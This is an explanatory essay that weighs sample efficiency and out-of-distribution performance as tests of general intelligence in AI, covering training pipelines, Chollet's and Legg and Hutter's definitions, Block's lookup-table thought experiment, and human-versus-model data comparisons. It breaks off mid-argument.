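# Sample efficiency and out-of-distribution performance as tests of general intelligence in AI

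## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal of building a machine whose competence carries over from one kind of task to another. Narrow systems do only one kind of task, such as translating text, playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. The term AGI came into use in the early 2000s. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, lists among the open disputes whether a general system must learn from as little data as a person does. Two criteria matter most in that dispute. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Out-of-distribution performance is how well the learner does on problems whose source differs from that of its training data in a way that matters to the task.

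The dispute has become harder to settle as the systems have improved. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, the language model of his employer Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's users certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. Yet models of this kind need more text than any person could get through. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates that someone who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour will have met roughly 200 million by adulthood. That figure is generous, since it assumes some fifteen hours of words a day for eighteen years. Developers train the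 leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and 15 trillion, a modest figure for 2026, is 75,000 times the person's total.

Many people would not count that ratio against calling the model generally intelligent. A proof is valid however its author studied, and Patel himself points out that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, which nobody can do with the schooling of one accountant. The ratio still matters because of fields for which nobody has prepared the data. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof does not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. A list of past successes cannot rule this out,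 because they may all be in fields that the training data covers.

### How developers build a model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report notes that outsiders know little about how companies build the most advanced models, so the best figures come from developers who publish theirs.

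Pretraining comes first and uses large amounts of text, including web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training maximises the average, over all texts in the collection, of Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and the probabilities P depend on the weights. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The penalty, −log P, is about 0.7 if the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 if it gave it 0.001. The formula contains nothing specific to French, chess or contract law, so the network learns about such subjects only where that helps it predict the next token.

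The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a second stage called mid-training. About 10 trillion of the K2 pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning that software generated them, so the total is not quite comparable to the amount of text a person reads.

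After pretraining, a network can continue almost any text but is not much good at answering requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the result as "knowledge without behavior". Most developers next use supervised fine-tuning. They collect demonstrations, each a request with a response worth copying, and use them to update the network's weights again. The training works much as it did before, except that the network is trained to predict only the tokens of the response.

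The amount of data used at this stage depends on what is counted. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this part of training, uses 9.01 million demonstrations containing 44.5 billion tokens. The model learns to imitate only 27.0 billion of those tokens, because the developers leave out users' turns, system messages and tool output. Mathematics and coding-agent work make up 18.8% of the demonstrations but 49.1% of the imitated tokens, so counting demonstrations gives a quite different picture from counting tokens. Language models can also write the demonstrations. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, generated mainly with two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. A count of the new model's examples leaves out the data used to train those two models.

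In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks instead of from demonstrations. Developers supply the tasks and a way to score the outcomes, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the complete attempts (rollouts) that scored well. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite for a program or a known answer to an arithmetic problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

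DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, while each failure is 0.25 below average and becomes less likely. If all 32 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. On this account, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. It failed the format check every time, and its reward stayed flat until its attempts began to differ.

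The data here are the tasks, the checks and the model's own attempts, which make up by far the largest share. The K2 Team trained separate specialists for five kinds of work. Its specialist for tool use made 4.74 million tool calls during a run that raised its average reward from 47.3% to 53.0%. Tools returned about 84% of the text in the search specialist's attempts. This stage also changes the weights, and the order of stages varies. DeepSeek fine-tunes each specialist on demonstrations, applies reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to match all the specialists. For its largest model, the K2 Team began with reinforcement learning, merged the specialists' weights, and then used demonstrations to close the remaining gaps.

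After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, apart from occasional further fine-tuning by the developer. But the model can still learn from its context, which is the prompt and anything else the surrounding software adds, and which varies between uses. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe in-context learning as picking up new patterns from examples in the prompt without updating the weights, even when those patterns did not occur in training.

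The distinction between prompt and weights is less sharp mathematically than this suggests. Dherin and colleagues show that, inside one block of a transformer (the standard design for language models), a context has the same effect as a small change to some of the block's weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer designs and tests it on Google's Gemma 3. With the calculated weight change and no prompt, the model produced the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt. But in ordinary use nobody stores that change, so the model returns to its original behavior once the prompt is removed.

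Notes and tools make the effect last longer. The software around a model, called its harness, can let it search the web, run code, or save notes that go into a later prompt. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) uses the term "model-external adaptation" for cases where experience changes the harness but not the network, as when a robot's controller keeps a corrected program for its next attempt. It also suggests restoring the old weights and checking what the system can still do, to find out where a skill is stored. Erasing the notes would show whether the skill depends on them.

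Learning in context and learning in the weights can help each other, though not reliably. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), adding weight updates by GRPO raised the average result under every method of learning from context. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, GRPO raised the success rate and another weight-update method lowered it, although both left fewer attempts unfinished.

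### A card game nobody has written down

Suppose a family has its own card game, with unwritten rules that nobody at the table can fully state, so guests learn by watching and making mistakes. If one guest plays sensibly after ten hands and another needs four hundred, the first is the more sample-efficient learner of this game. Whether the game is out of distribution depends on what each guest has played before. For a lifelong whist player, whist with one odd rule is hardly out of distribution. A game in which players want to lose tricks in some suits, and must work out which, is clearly out of distribution for that player, because it punishes whist habits and playing it well takes more than those habits.

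A learner can do well on sample efficiency and poorly on out-of-distribution performance, or the reverse. The guest who needs four hundred hands may end up playing a very unfamiliar game well, while the guest who needs three may have played a near-copy for years. Raw counts of practice are hard to compare because learners differ in their priors, which are what they bring to a task before seeing any data from it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the teenager's thirty hours at the wheel are fine-tuning on top of years of other experience, so comparing them with a self-driving car's whole training set proves less than it seems to.

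A language model could learn to play the family's game in several ways. Its developers could record fifty thousand hands and fine-tune the model on them. They could build a simulator for it to practise in, though somebody would first have to work out the rules. Or the family could describe ten hands in a prompt, and the model could play from those examples with its weights unchanged. The model might play the same cards in all three cases, so someone who saw only the finished result might not notice a difference. The difference would appear when the family took up a new game. In the first two cases the developers would have to collect more hands or build another simulator, while in the third the family would type descriptions of another ten hands.

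### What it can do, how it got there, what it could learn next

Whether a system can do a task, how it acquired the skill, and what it could learn next are separate questions, but people arguing about AGI often conflate them. Checking a system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would answer only the first. IEEE's overview reports a related objection, that passing a benchmark cannot show how a system solved the problem. Researchers need to know what was in a system's training data and how much practice it had to learn how it acquired a skill. They also have to test it on something new to find out what it could learn next.

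Even specialists can easily slip between defining general intelligence by how well a system learns and defining it by what the system can already do. Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, he offered two definitions of AGI. The first is an artificial system that can match the learning efficiency of a human, in line with the AI researcher François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The second is AI for which people can no longer come up with problems that humans can solve and it cannot. The first definition concerns what a system could learn next, and the second concerns only what it can do now. A system could in principle meet the second and fail the first if its developers covered new kinds of problem faster than people thought of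 them. Kamradt also said, correctly at the time, that no AI had beaten a single level of the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3. By September 2026, frontier models matched or beat its human baseline.

Two accounts of present AI systems fit most of their record. The first is that training across many fields has given them general competence, an ability to master new fields that is perhaps uneven but of the same sort as a capable person's. The second is that they have broad but narrow competence: they are skilled in many fields (broad), but each skill was learned from data about its field and reaches little beyond that data (narrow), so they have little ability to master a field that training did not cover. Patel leans towards the second account. He thinks recent progress has come mainly from wider and better data, and he doubts that models have become much more efficient at learning from it.

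The truth may well lie between the two accounts, and it may differ from field to field. A model might learn new board games from a prompt but make no progress in a new science. The accounts differ mainly in what they imply about a field for which no examples exist yet. If the models have general competence, they should become good at it after a modest amount of experience, as a capable newcomer would. If they instead have many narrow competences, they will stay poor at it until somebody collects the data, even if they prove many theorems in the meantime.

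## Intelligence defined as the efficiency of learning

Kamradt's first definition of AGI, an artificial system that learns as efficiently as a human, rests on an argument that Chollet (2019) sets out at length in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and could probably have learned many other things. This inference depends on how people acquire skills. A machine can acquire the same skill in other ways, and then its good play is much weaker evidence of an ability to learn.

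The first premise is that skill at a task depends heavily on priors and experience, not just on how good the learner is at learning. The second is that developers can supply unlimited amounts of both. An engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ-test question and writes the method into a program has supplied priors. The program will answer the questions correctly, but only because the engineer worked out the solution, and Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper that hold the proof of a theorem. Supplying experience takes even less thought. A program could store a huge number of game positions, each with a good move, and handle a new position by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough positions it would master any video game that its developers can run as often as they like, but it would generalise no better than it did with only a few positions stored.

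Chollet gives a real example, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

If both premises hold, two systems with equal skill can differ without limit in their ability to learn, so skill alone cannot measure that ability. Chollet goes further and holds that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. This seems too strong, because developers can build skill into a system only where somebody has the answers or can generate practice. Nobody could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Claude, because nobody had one, so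 the proof is evidence that the model can go well beyond stored answers in mathematics. But developers could have supplied much of the mathematical skill behind it with textbooks and practice problems.

### The formula and a small example

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. He measures these using the lengths of computer programs. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given r as input. If r contains most of s, H(s | r) is small.

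Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level of skill. Then:

- Priors, P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before any training.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD = H(S | F, system at the start) / H(S), where F is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. This is the share of the solution still missing when F and the starting system are both available. If F already works on the test, GD is 0.
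- Experience, E, is a sum over the steps of training. Each step contributes H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data), divided by H(S). It is the relevant information that the step offers and the system does not yet have.

The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to assess the system. θ is the required skill, and ω is the value the assessor places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time loses about half the credit.

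Suppose S for the family's card game is 1,000 bits long. Two systems, Fast and Slow, each start with 200 of those bits, so P = 0.2. Given F and either starting system, 500 bits of S are still missing, so GD = 0.5. The family plays the same ten hands over and over, and each hand holds 40 bits of relevant information. Fast learns all 40 on the first pass, so its experience is 10 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.4. Slow learns only 4 bits of a hand per pass, so it has 40 bits left to learn on the first pass, 36 on the second and so on down to 4 on the tenth. These add up to 220 bits a hand, so its experience is 10 × 220 / 1,000 = 2.2. Both now play equally well. With ω and θ set to 1 and no other possible curriculum, Fast scores 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and Slow scores 0.5 / 2.4 = 0.21, a quarter as much.

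A third system might contain the finished program from the start, so its P is 1. GD can never exceed 1 − P, because having F as well cannot make the missing part of the program longer. This system's GD is therefore 0, and it scores 0 however well it plays.

Of the trillions of tokens in pretraining, E includes only information that is relevant to the task and still new to the learner. The 75,000-fold ratio between a modest training set and a person's lifetime of words is therefore not the ratio of their experience in Chollet's sense. Nobody has calculated that ratio, and nobody is likely to, because no program can compute H in general. For a language model, the calculation also depends on the chosen starting point. Knowledge gained in pretraining counts as experience if the system is the untrained network, but as priors if it is the finished model reading a prompt.

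Chollet does not claim that his formula is the only correct definition of intelligence. It is useful in practice because he derives rules from it for comparing systems fairly. The systems should be able to learn the same tasks and should start from similar priors. The assessor should then choose a level of skill that all of them can reach and find which one needed the least experience to reach it. Chollet's ARC puzzles were an attempt to build a test on these rules.

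### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. System-centric generalisation requires only that the situation be new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation requires that it also be new to the developer, who is in effect treated as part of the system.

The difference matters whenever developers can see what kind of test is coming. A company might study a public benchmark and write 100,000 practice problems of the same kinds. Every item on the real test may then be new to the model, and a high score would accurately measure its skill at those kinds of problem. But the company's staff, not the model, would have recognised the kinds of problem. Chollet made this criticism of the multi-task benchmarks of 2019, because AI developers knew all the tasks in advance and could prepare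 their systems for them.

He also sorts generalisation by how far it reaches. A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a familiar source in a familiar task, as when a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, across a wide range of fields. In 2019 he thought that only people and possibly some other animals had it, and that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached the broad level. That judgement is seven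 years old and is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The levels of generalisation help to separate the two accounts of present AI systems. A model with only local generalisation in ten thousand tasks would be competent at many tasks, but narrowly so in each.

### Rival definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by results. An agent acts in an environment, which sends back observations and rewards, and the agent is intelligent to the extent that it collects reward in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

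Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

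Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight in Υ. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, earns a high reward at chess and almost none anywhere else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that tabulates which action has brought reward after each observation. Chollet would agree with them on this point, but they differ over priors. Υ gives some credit for fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward in the meantime, but an agent that already knows its environments loses none. Legg and Hutter also leave computing resources out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

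The weak point of Legg and Hutter's measure is that it gives the most weight to performance in simple environments. They justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, and the objection has some force, since it may be sensible to prefer simple hypotheses without thinking that doing well in simple environments matters most. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the environments' descriptions, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change the ranking of agents. Chollet objects to any single scale for all possible minds. People are very good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one, so he thinks generality makes sense only relative to a chosen scope, and he chooses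 the human one.

The charter that the AI company OpenAI adopted in 2018 defines AGI more commercially, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In effect, this sets the threshold at half of such work. It does not matter how the systems came to do the work, so a developer could reach the threshold by covering one occupation after another. An employer who only wants the accounts done has no reason to object, and even Chollet accepts task-specific skill as the right measure when people only want the task done as specified. But if the work changes, a system that met the threshold on last year's list of jobs may have no way to learn the new ones. The definition may also matter less to OpenAI than it did. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 are less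 about a future AGI and more about the present.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposes dropping generality altogether and argues that not even people are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him easily, and people think he is good at chess only because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. Chollet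 already grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues treat as a contradiction in his position.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They say this is close to Chollet's definition, apart from the word "general" and his insistence on human benchmarks. They do not discuss a larger difference, which is that Chollet measures how much experience a system needs to learn, not how fast it learns. A program that plays fifty million simulated games overnight adapts quickly but uses experience very inefficiently, and Goldfeder and colleagues expressly welcome self-play and large-scale simulation as ways to surpass human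 performance. Unlike Chollet, they also do not discount skill that comes from priors. They leave "useful" undefined, so the range of tasks the system must be able to learn is still open.

Goldfeder and colleagues' case against rival definitions is uneven. They fairly object that testing OpenAI's definition would take an ever-growing list of benchmarks, and they reject as too narrow Hendrycks and co-authors' definition, which takes a well-educated adult as the standard. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems, against definitions that cover everything computable. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007, since the theorem gives every problem equal weight and their measure does not. Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialists will outperform generalists, so the same AI should not be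 used both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry. But they make an exception for general systems with specialised parts, which makes it hard to think of a result that would count against the prediction.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make the opposite proposal, which is to keep the concept of generality and drop intelligence. They argue that nobody has a stable definition of intelligence and that benchmarks meant to test it predict little. In their data, models that score higher on the ARC puzzles do not reliably rank higher on LMArena, which records which models' answers people prefer. This is a reason to doubt that ARC scores predict popularity, but popularity is an odd measure of ability. They define generality as a model's expected performance over tasks drawn at random from some distribution Q.

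To argue that this needs no hidden quality called intelligence, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One tunes the robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another assumes a single underlying athletic ability, but no such ability fits all three sports. The third optimises average performance over all three and succeeds. But they stipulate these outcomes, and the successful robot was trained on polo, so the example shows only that training on a task helps with that task. Their mathematical result has the same limit. Learning from n tasks tightens the guarantee on a model's average error by a factor of about √n, but the guarantee covers only future tasks drawn from the same distribution Q.

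They add a more useful refinement. Two models can have the same average but fail in different places, one on scattered easy tasks and the other only on the hardest, so they plot success against difficulty and take generality as 1 divided by the spread of that curve. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing above it has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.1. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models with equal total success. Between two such models, a lower generality would indicate the one that fails at random on tasks it should find easy.

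### A lookup table and a slow learner

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is a difficult test case for all these definitions. Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what has been typed so far and types the next line. It can answer anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

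The machine learns nothing, but even a test of learning would not reveal this within the hour. If somebody explains the family's card game to it, it will play sensibly, because the programmers wrote a sensible reply to every explanation that anyone could type.

The opposite kind of learner needs far more practice than anyone else and ends up knowing the most. The definitions treat the two cases as follows.

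| Intelligence or AGI as | Lookup table | Slow learner who ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of learning | Scores 0, since its priors contain every answer | Scores low at any skill that others reach, high at skills that only it reaches |
| Reward over all environments | Scores as high as its table is wide | Depends on how long the environments go on paying |
| Share of valuable work | Qualifies if the table covers the work | Qualifies once it has finished learning |
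| Speed of adaptation | Seems to adapt instantly until the table runs out | Fits the definition but does badly on the measure |
| Average success over tasks | Scores high on any task in the table | Scores high once it has finished learning |

In an example from Legg and Hutter, a slow learner overtakes a fast one only if the task lasts long enough. The fast learner quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and keeps doing so. The slow learner explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the fast learner leads by 90 to 36. The two draw level at turn 640, and by turn 1,000 the slow learner is ahead by 936 to 900. In Υ, which agent scores higher depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

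Under Chollet's formula, which system is more efficient can depend on the level of skill required, so systems can't be given a single ranking until someone specifies that level. In the card-game example, Slow would score a quarter of what Fast does at any level that both reach on those terms. If the assessor sets the required level, θ, above the best that Fast can ever do, no curriculum succeeds for Fast, so it scores 0 and Slow scores higher. Chollet also has a variant of the formula that replaces the fixed θ with each system's own best skill, which lets a slow learner make up for its extra experience if its final skill is valuable enough. This seems right, since a scientist who takes twenty years to master a field and then transforms it is not less intelligent in every sense than a student who passes the exam after a week.

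The lookup table is a clearer case, and only Chollet's definition rules it out. The definition includes a term, P, that measures what the system contains before the task begins, and watching the machine answer questions cannot reveal this.

One reply is that the machine could not exist. By Block's own rough figures, it would have to store about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports a calculation from the laws of physics that a machine relying only on memorised conversations could keep up its side of a conversation for no more than a few seconds. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Shieber's point is more useful for judging real systems. If a model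 holds a sensible conversation for an hour, pure memorising cannot explain it. The model must be generalising to some extent, but the conversation doesn't show how far. Block himself suggests that a small table plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people would, and a machine like that could exist.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion on different grounds. He argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, so there is no need to consider its internal workings.

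Legg and Hutter consider an agent intelligent if it solves a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Many people who use AI at work would say the same, and they would be right about a skill the agent has already learned.

Block's best reply is a story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, a method he got from a comic book. Block uses the story to show that the ordinary concept of intelligence excludes borrowed performance. In practice, anyone who knows Jones's method can also predict that he will fail as soon as he has to play one opponent alone, which could not be predicted from the record of his two games.

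Legg and Hutter can also answer this, because Υ covers every environment, including a game against a single opponent. An agent with a very high Υ would have no such gap, so examining its method would not reveal one. But nobody can test an agent in every environment. Evaluations sample a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, mostly of kinds the developers knew about, and evaluators have to guess how the system will do on the rest. Whether the system learned from ten examples or ten million matters a good deal for that guess.

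## Sample efficiency, and why people seem to need less data

Writers on AI use "sample efficiency" for at least four ways of counting a learner's examples. Some count all the data used to train a system from random weights. Others count the data that an already knowledgeable system needs to learn one more skill. Both are forms of training-sample efficiency, because the data changes the weights. For in-context learning, where the weights stay fixed, researchers count the examples in the prompt. For an agent that acts in a game or a kitchen, they usually count interactions with the environment, in moves or hours of play. This is called action efficiency when the environment is unfamiliar and the agent is compared with a person.

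A system can be very sample-inefficient if we count all its training data, but efficient if we count only the data it needs for a new task. Frontier language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but in September 2026 they matched or beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar games in few moves. At the opposite extreme, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns an Atari game from two hours of play, its only training data, and knows nothing but that game. Anyone who claims that people are far more sample-efficient than AI therefore needs to say which data they are counting. Usually they are counting all the training data.

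### The comparison with people

Patel's totals are 10 to 200 trillion tokens for language models and 200 million words for a person, a ratio of 50,000 to a million. His phrase "close to a million fold" fits only the top of that range. Tokens are also a little shorter than words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the conversion in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the range drops to between 38,000 and 770,000. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for young children and 1 to 10 trillion for many language models, a ratio of 10,000 to a million.

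But these ratios don't account for how much skill each learner ends up with. A frontier model can discuss the tax law of many countries and write in dozens of languages, and some of its training tokens went toward those skills. *Reading Without a Reader* makes a fairer comparison because it measures only grammar. It follows small models on a test of whether they assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. After about 300 billion tokens, a model with 410 million parameters (weights) got 80.5% of these right. Its training text was roughly 2,300 times the 100 million words a child has met by the age of thirteen. The paper treats the comparison as illustrative only, since a child's words come with things to look at and people who answer.

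Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, goes further and gives language models a child's words. He first fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in which the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If κ were 1, each hour of listening would count for as much as the hour before. His estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds that a child says a given word rise by a factor of about 2.7 between 20 and 22 months, compared with 1.1 if κ were 1.

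Frank then trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Its κ stayed near 1. So the children learned more from each additional word as they heard more, but the model did not, although the words were of the same kind. Frank suggests this is because children's memory and processing speed mature, and because children learn how to learn, using words they know to work out new ones. His analysis of the children uses age as its measure of experience, so it can't separate the two causes. The result also doesn't carry over directly to frontier models, because in-context learning, the most obvious candidate for learning to learn in a machine, typically appears only after training on far more than 24 million words.

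Patel's other main example is driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more. That is about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system on. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the hours a sixteen-year-old has been awake. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, though the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both totals only approximate the amount of training data, because developers don't train on every mile.

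Patel finds the strongest sign of inefficiency in how models learn skills after pretraining. He writes that each further skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to produce worked examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence for the totals. He infers the need for experts from what AI companies buy, and a company that wants a model to be reliable at a job will buy more than the minimum needed for competence. His point holds for skills that developers train into the weights, but a current model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once in its prompt, with no experts involved.

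### From the gap to a missing ability

People reach a given level of skill with much less data than current training methods need. If this advantage doesn't come from other kinds of data or from inborn knowledge, people must have a better way of learning that current AI lacks. In that case, AI couldn't become skilled in fields with little data until somebody discovered that way of learning.

Yarrow Bouchard makes a version of this argument in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which lists data efficiency and generalisation among six problems that researchers would have to solve before reaching AGI. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could not learn the game by reinforcement learning from scratch, so DeepMind first trained it to imitate 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years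 of continuous play. Bouchard says AlphaStar also played 60,000 years of games against itself, though a calculation from DeepMind's published training speeds gives a figure closer to 13,300. Either figure is far more than any professional player's practice.

Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. Readers objected, and one pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on the first set of ARC puzzles, each of which gives only a few examples of the pattern to find. The results of September 2026 make the claim even harder to defend. But Bouchard's argument about training doesn't depend on it. A model that learns quickly from a prompt may still have needed trillions of tokens of training to gain that ability, and a field too large to fit in a prompt might still require training.

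The argument depends most on its middle step, the claim that people have neither other data nor inborn knowledge to draw on. Patel considers three objections to this claim.

### Evolution and the senses

Comparing a child's few years of learning with a network that starts from random weights may be unfair, because evolution has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, which could count as pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Even his figure is too high, since 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. So the genome cannot contain a finished set of connection strengths. Patel thinks evolution more probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which are the quantities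 that learning is meant to reduce.

This is a good argument against inherited weights but not against inherited knowledge in general, because a short piece of the right knowledge can save a learner a great deal of data. The video game experiments described below show roughly how much. Patel's second reply avoids this problem. Even if pretraining were the equivalent of evolution, a pretrained model should learn its next skill from about as little data as a person needs, and he thinks it doesn't.

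The second objection is that a child sees, touches and moves as well as hearing words. Patel puts a childhood's sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but other ways of counting give far more. Neuroscientists estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of twelve, that makes 2 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, the child has had over ten times as much data as the model.

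Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. Nearly all sensory data is visual, so a blind child gets a small fraction of a sighted child's data, yet has no general difficulty in learning. This seems to refute the idea that the volume of sensory data explains human learning. He is less convincing about deaf people. He says that those who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but a child who grows up among signers sees language all day. Blind and deaf children also handle objects, try things out and get answers from other people. Their case does not rule out the possibility that a modest amount of this experience teaches more than a large amount of text.

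### What a bigger network would save

The third objection is that the brain is bigger than frontier models. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps people learn from less data because they have more connections. We can work through this objection with a formula.

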